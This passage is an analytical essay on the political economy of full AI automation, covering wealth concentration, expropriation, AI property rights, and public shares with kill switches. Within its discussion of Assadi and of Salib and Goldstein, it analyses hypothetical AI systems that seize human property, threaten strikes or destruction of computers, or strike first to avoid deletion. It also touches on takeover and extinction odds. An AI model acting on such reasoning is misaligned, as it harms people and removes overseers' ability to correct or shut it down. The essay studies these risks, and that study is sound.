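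Trammell and Patel suggest that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally, would not discourage saving in an AK economy, because it takes the same share whenever people spend. But it would not stop wealth from becoming more concentrated, so they also favor steep taxes on capital and large inheritances. They admit that capital could escape these taxes by moving abroad unless governments cooperated.

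They also think democracy could survive because people who aren't needed for production may still be able to cause destruction. A critic replying below the essay objects that biological weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. A government that feared its citizens might reduce their number or watch them more closely. I find the critic more persuasive, since a threat gives a ruler as much reason to disarm people as to pay them.

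Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes an even worse possibility, which he calls a tail risk. He argues that throughout history, the owners of capital have depended on workers and skilled people, who have depended on them in turn. If AI ended this dependence, the elite would have reason to undo public education and no reason to pay for a basic income, and might eventually see no reason for most people to exist.

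Unlike Drago and Laine, Carvalho thinks growth might never take off and output could shrink dramatically. One danger he describes is that people who expect to lose to machines will stop learning difficult skills and will have fewer successful people to learn from. Machines might then replace people partly because people had become less capable. Losing those skills would be terrible for them, but it would reduce output only while production still needed the skills. The argument therefore applies better to a badly managed transition than to full automation.

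*Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) presents a model in which automation can make even the owners of capital poorer. The model combines increasing returns, which make large-scale production cheaper, with spending patterns that change as people get richer. Suppose a new phone costs 1,000 to design and 1 per unit to make. The company can break even by charging 11 if it has 100 buyers, but it has to charge 101 if it has only ten. An elite that impoverished everyone else could therefore lose the mass market that had made its own purchases cheap.

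This would give owners a selfish reason to share, but that reason might not last. Full automation would also make design cheaper, so companies could profit from smaller markets. And rich owners could use the machines for projects that need no customers, such as colonizing Mars, an example Drago and Laine mention.

### Is full automation a choice?

Acemoglu doesn't think any of this is inevitable. In his Nobel lecture, he argues that companies choose whether to develop AI that replaces workers or AI that makes them more productive. He and Pascual Restrepo attribute 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the American wage structure since 1980 to the uneven effects of automation. He thinks technology companies favored automation partly because they could sell it to large businesses, and partly because their leaders tended to see workers as fallible and dispensable. If companies automate jobs that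 people still do better, output could fall as well as wages.

Trammell and Patel reply that efforts to steer technology can't work forever. If growth continues and workers keep a fixed share of income, wages will rise without limit. At some point a machine that can replace a person will be cheaper than that person, however expensive it was to develop. A government could ban the machine, but it would have to maintain the ban as the profit from building the machine kept growing.

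The reply is convincing about the very long run, but it leaves open when the machines will become cheap enough. Even a delay could help workers, as the history of South Africa's Black trade unions suggests. People will find it easier to win a share of the machines, or courts that can protect that share, while a strike can still stop production.

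## Would an AI owner who respected others' property fall behind?

A company or state that refused to rob anyone would still have to compete with rivals that robbed others. Taking property could make those rivals richer even if it added nothing to total output, and an owner that fell far enough behind might lose its own property too.

### Can an honest owner copy a ruthless one?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, considered a world that people share with AI systems whose goals differ from theirs. He assumed that for every strategy such a system could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use a matching strategy and gain about as much. If the system builds chip factories, for example, the people can use their own AI to do the same. People who started with 99 percent of the world's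 resources could then expect to keep about 99 percent of the influence.

"Stealing" here means copying a rival's plan. Wei Dai warned in a comment on Christiano's post that some readers take the word to mean theft. Christiano replied that he meant the idea as a premise for other arguments, such as an argument that a particular way of building AI would turn out well enough. The premise can fail even if nobody takes anyone's property, because it is easier to train an AI to pursue a goal that people can check, such as profit, than one they can't, such as justice.

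An owner who respects property can still do most of what a ruthless one does to grow, such as building data centers, training better models and arming itself for defense. But it has to pay 20 for a farm worth 20, so buying the farm leaves it about as rich as before. A rival that seizes the farm gains the whole 20, and an owner who respects property can't do the same.

### What does one seizure change?

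Suppose two owners hold 50 each and weak third parties hold 20. One owner seizes the 20, and the other refuses to take anything. The table shows each party's share of all wealth in this case and some variations.

| Situation | Ruthless owner | Restrained owner | Third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 41.7% | 41.7% | 16.7% |
| After one seizure | 58.3% | 41.7% | 0% |
| After a seizure that destroys half of what it takes | 54.5% | 45.5% | 0% |
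| 20 years after the full seizure, if more seizures add 3 points a year to growth | 69.7% | 30.3% | 0% |
| 50 years after, on the same terms | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |

The restrained owner has about 42 percent of the total both before and after the seizure. The two owners started out equal, but the rival is now 1.4 times as rich, and that ratio stays the same if both grow equally fast afterward. A single seizure sets the restrained owner back, but does far less harm to it than to the third parties, for whom it is a disaster.

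Repeated seizures are more dangerous. In the last two rows, both owners grow by 19 percent a year from their own investment, and the ruthless one adds 3 percentage points by taking new wealth from other people. The table doesn't count those people's wealth until the ruthless owner takes it. Continued seizures require a steady supply of victims, such as newcomers with savings. If the supply runs out, the extra growth stops and the owners' shares stop changing.

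The same arithmetic applies whenever restraint slows an owner down, even if nobody steals. Joe Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025) gives the example of "locust-like" value systems, which care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. An owner who leaves a forest standing has less to reinvest than an owner with locust-like values would.

The ruthless owner might also attack the restrained one. Suppose an attacker has to be twice as rich as its target to win. One seizure leaves the ruthless owner well short of that, but its extra 3 points of growth would get it there in about 14 years. If an attacker needs only 1.3 times its target's wealth, the first seizure is enough. So the risk of restraint depends heavily on whether future weapons favor attack or defense, which nobody knows.

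Third parties have reason to trust the restrained owner, an advantage that a ruthless rival would find hard to copy. Before the seizure, the restrained owner could offer to defend them in exchange for their help, and together they would hold 70 against the rival's 50. But this works only if the third parties have something to contribute.

A restrained owner can also lose because it cares what happens to others. Suppose either owner can launch an attack that has a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of ruining both sides. If neither attacks, each has an even chance of winning. Both value winning at 3 and ruin at 0. The ruthless owner also values a rival's victory at 0, but the restrained one values it at 2 because people would at least survive.

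The ruthless owner will attack if it gets the chance, because attacking is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to it, more than the 1.5 it expects from peace. If the restrained owner has to move first, attacking is worth 1.8 to it, waiting to be attacked is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and surrendering is worth 2. So it surrenders, even though its weapons are just as good. Copying a rival's strategy works best when one side's loss is always the other's gain, which isn't true of a war that could ruin both.

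### Would every owner fear being next?

Even ruthless owners have property to lose, which might restrain them. Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* makes this argument about a future in which AI systems own property. (Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories.) He thinks such systems would leave human property alone even if they could easily take it.

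Assadi's main example is Alaska, where he values all the property that the federal government doesn't own at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and divide the money, and Alaska would lose a war over it. Assadi accepts that this doesn't happen partly because other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the main reason is that everyone else would wonder who was next, and would work and invest less.

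He also points to Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalized industry, took the peasants' grain and tried to abolish money. In an interview he said industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures can't account for the whole collapse.

The argument doesn't require people to be useful. Assadi imagines an economy in which AI systems do all the work and people live on income from land and shares. If the strongest systems seized this property because people no longer produce anything, weaker systems would expect to lose their own savings once newer models replaced them. They might demand higher wages, stop working or threaten to destroy the computers they run on. The strongest systems could decide that seizing human property isn't worth the risk of a general strike.

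This protects people less the more their property is worth. Suppose the strongest systems earn 20 a year by trading with weaker ones, and seizing human property would bring them another 5 a year. They lose by seizing it if the weaker systems respond by cutting trade with them by more than a quarter. If it would bring them 30 a year, they gain by seizing it even if all the trade stops.

This reasoning applies to more than machines. A handful of companies that owned most of the world's AI would have the same reason to respect each other's property, and perhaps everyone else's.

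### Would the fear survive a large gap in power?

In February 2026, Daniel Filan put several objections to Assadi in episode 48 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. One was that the strong could rob only those who don't do useful work. Assadi replied that every AI system will eventually end up in that group. If upgrades could save AI systems from this, he asked, why couldn't people be upgraded too? Filan thought that would be harder, since nobody designed the human brain to accept updates.

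Tasmania is the hardest historical case for Assadi's argument. Its people had lived apart from the rest of the world for at least 10,000 years when British settlers arrived in the early nineteenth century. The settlers took the whole island and killed many of its inhabitants, and the government moved most of the survivors to a smaller island, where most of them died. Assadi himself calls this the most plausible case of total expropriation benefiting the people who did it.

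He replies that the gap in technology was enormous, that the Tasmanians had no government to negotiate with, and that they and the British had never shared a system of property. By contrast, people and AI systems would trade under the same laws for decades before the gap became that large.

Shared laws didn't protect the Cherokee, who had treaties with the United States and a Supreme Court ruling in their favor. Assadi argues that taking their land was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because other tribes then had little reason to trust American promises, and the later wars cost more. This may be true for the country as a whole, but the Georgians who won land in the lottery still gained from the seizure because they didn't pay for most of those wars.

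Filan raised a related worry that one seizure could set off others. Suppose each of 100 AI systems has a 0.5 percent chance of starting to expropriate people. The chance that at least one does is about 39 percent. Once property is no longer safe, the rest have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" and suggested that the systems might police each other. That is possible, but the American government failed to police its own settlers.

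Filan also asked about partial expropriation, which has been much more common than total expropriation. Assadi agreed, and used this point to argue that conquerors rarely take everything. Britain let some Indian royal houses keep their lands throughout British rule. By one account, the Mongols planned to turn northern China into pasture until an adviser persuaded them to tax its people instead.

These examples support Assadi's argument less than he suggests, because the conquerors usually needed some of the people they conquered. The Mongols wanted taxes from Chinese farmers, and the British found local princes useful for governing. Conquerors would not spare people for their taxes if those people produced nothing.

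Fear of being next also does little to prevent partial taking. Thomas Jefferson hoped that Native nations would take up European-style farming and then need perhaps a tenth of their land, so that the United States could acquire the rest through what Assadi calls a semi-coerced sale. Assadi thinks this was economically rational but doesn't call it just. If strong AI owners took 90 percent of what people had and called it a settlement, other owners might see no threat to themselves.

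### What if AI systems learn to cooperate in ways people can't?

People don't sign contracts with ants, and Filan suggested that advanced AI might regard people the same way if it had a way of cooperating that people couldn't take part in. For example, AI systems might run accurate simulations of each other to check whether a partner would cheat.

Assadi draws on the researcher Katja Grace's argument that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. People could hire ants to clean the insides of pipes if the ants understood the offer. AI systems can already talk to people, so trade can continue at whatever level people understand. Amazon doesn't take the cart of a man selling ice cream on a beach, even though he knows little about how Amazon organizes its business.

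However, Amazon would have to answer to a government much stronger than itself, and the ice cream seller is safe partly because Amazon doesn't control the police and the courts. If the strongest AI owners did control them, we could learn little from the comparison.

Assadi also replies that there may be no further leap in the ability to cooperate, and that if there are several, the systems that manage one will still fear those that manage the next. He adds that AI systems may find it hard to trust each other, because a neural network's workings are obscure even to the network itself. To enforce an agreement, two systems could jointly build a third, but either might hide a back door in it.

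Assadi concedes that his argument fails if a single AI quickly surpasses everyone else, since it would need no trading partners and have nobody left to frighten. The argument also weakens if a tightly organized group of AI systems appears suddenly. He puts the chance of an explosive improvement in AI software at 5 to 10 percent, partly because he thinks progress depends on a growing supply of chips and data. But AI now does a growing share of the research at companies such as Anthropic, which makes a sudden advance harder to dismiss.

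He told AXRP that he guessed the risk of human extinction or enslavement would be about 5 to 10 percent if AI systems had property rights, and perhaps twice as high if they didn't. So even he doesn't think giving AI systems these rights would make people safe.

### Whom would the fear leave out?

Whether a seizure makes people fear being next depends on whether they think it could happen to people like them. When Georgia took Cherokee land, a white farmer in Ohio had no reason to worry about his own farm. The sugar planters of Barbados protected each other's property while owning most of the island's people. In both places, the powerful protected property only for people like themselves, and this arrangement lasted for generations. A few AI owners could do the same if they treated seizures from one another as a threat and seizures from everyone else as routine.

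Filan made a similar point about pigs. If people believed that robbing the weak sets a dangerous example, they might stop eating animals so that future AI would learn to treat the weak better. Most people haven't stopped, and Filan thinks most people who work on AI risk aren't vegetarian either. Assadi replied that pigs don't respect anyone else's rights, and that hardly anyone has thought about the example they are setting for AI. He also said that perhaps he should become a vegetarian again.

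The argument also doesn't protect people who own nothing. Someone who spent her savings after losing her job has no shares for anyone to respect, and she can fall into poverty without anyone violating property rights. She might still be able to cause trouble, and Assadi notes that weak groups have often made war expensive for strong ones. But a strong owner could respond by disarming her.

### Would it help if AI systems had rights?

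Assadi built on *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), in which a law professor and a philosopher argue that advanced AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They propose these rights to make people safer, and their argument doesn't depend on whether AI has feelings.

They start from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked. If people and an AI with different goals leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Under present law, a company can delete an AI whose goals it dislikes, so the AI has little to lose by striking first.

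A right not to be deleted wouldn't reliably solve this. In one version, people make the AI work for them but treat it well enough that it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500, so it does better by obeying than by fighting. But suppose a surprise attack is worth only 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AI will obey only if it gets more than 1,000, which leaves people with less than 3,000. They would rather leave it alone, and the AI then does best by attacking. The AI might also doubt any promise of good treatment, since people could gain by breaking it.

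Both sides gain from trade. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each has earned 5,001, more than it could get from a surprise attack. The AI might, for example, design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. A court could enforce a deal of that size, but it couldn't enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, because if the AI broke that promise there might be no one left to bring a case.

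Salib and Goldstein leave out impatience, which they say would generally just mean that more exchanges are needed. But if the parties are impatient enough, no number of exchanges will suffice. If each exchange is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, an endless series adds up to only 3,000. Trade prevents an attack only if it is frequent and valuable compared with what an attacker could seize.

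The AI also has to keep wanting something that people can supply. Salib and Goldstein say their proposal gives people no lasting safety if human labor becomes worthless to AI. They hope comparative advantage will prevent this. For example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of legal work. She gains by paying a slower accountant $300 to do them.

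An AI that is better than people at everything might still hire them. If it is short of chips, it could pay people to look after its servers and keep its computing power for more valuable work. But if it is short of energy, people use up energy it needs. It would then do better to seize the power plants, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge.

Some evidence from human conflicts is encouraging. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, each side had something to offer the other, so the studies don't show what happens when one side has nothing to offer.

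Rights could also make AI more dangerous. A moderately powerful system might use its earnings to grow until it no longer needed to trade or to avoid conflict. A reader of the article's online summary, *AI rights for human safety*, asked whether capable systems with property rights would soon own everything. Salib and Goldstein replied that this depends on whether people keep an advantage in producing some goods. Assadi expects AI systems to own most property eventually, whether or not his proposal is adopted.

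Companies might not build AI systems that could keep their own wages. Assadi answers that a company could train a system to hand over its wages willingly, or the company could keep a stake in the system's earnings. Filan objects that a company able to train such a system could probably also train it to respect people, which would make property rights less necessary. Assadi replies that later systems may drift from the first ones' goals.

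### Would a share in the machines be any safer?

Most people own too little to live on without wages, so any protection for property would leave them poor unless someone gave them a claim on the machines. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare ways of doing this once AI can do nearly all paid work. They rank the main proposals by how much control over capital each one gives people:

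- **Universal basic income.** The government pays everyone cash, and people influence the machines only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate the owners.
- **A sovereign wealth fund.** The state owns shares on the public's behalf. It can vote as a shareholder and collect dividends even if a company moves abroad.
- **Universal basic capital.** Each person owns shares directly, perhaps with limits on selling them.
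- **Basic capital with kill switches.** Each person can also shut down some of the machines, much as workers can now stop production by going on strike.

The case for more control is that a government might stop paying a basic income once it no longer needed its citizens' work. Trammell and Ho think this may be too pessimistic, because rich countries already pay large sums to elderly and disabled people whose labor they don't need. Rich taxpayers also support a legal system that punishes any of them who cheat. Still, elderly people today can vote and have children who work, and nobody has seen whether such payments would last if hardly anyone worked.

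They also describe a world where robot owners value each other's cooperation and happen to cooperate only with owners who make an annual gift to everyone else. They know of nobody who proposes relying on this arrangement, which a shock or a new bargain among the owners could end. Assadi's argument has a similar weakness, since it depends on owners continuing to see stealing from outsiders as a threat to themselves.

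Capital that people own through the state isn't fully secure, even in a democracy. Alaska's state fund invests oil money and pays every resident a yearly dividend. In 2016, after oil revenue had fallen, the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, so residents got $1,022 each instead of roughly $2,050. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend depended on the ordinary budget. The fund's principal has stronger protection because Alaska's constitution forbids spending it.

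Shares held in people's own names would be harder to take quietly, since a government would have to cancel them instead of just paying less. But they would still be only entries in a register, which courts would have to enforce. People could also lose their shares without any seizure. In the early 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply because they needed money at once. Limits on selling would reduce this danger but make the public's shares different from other owners' shares.

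The kind of shares the public holds could matter a great deal if owners protect only people like themselves. A government could easily cancel a special class of "citizen shares" without alarming anyone else. If the public held the same shares as founders and pension funds, a law canceling them would also threaten powerful people, who would have reason to fear being next. The government could still exempt its friends from such a law.

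Kill switches would give people power that didn't depend on a judge, but Trammell and Ho warn that a badly designed system would carry immense risks. Someone could threaten to shut down a water plant unless he got more than his share, which is a more dangerous form of the hold-out problem. A ruler who meant to seize the machines would disable the switches first. The switches would therefore be most useful if people had them before any owner was strong enough to take them away.
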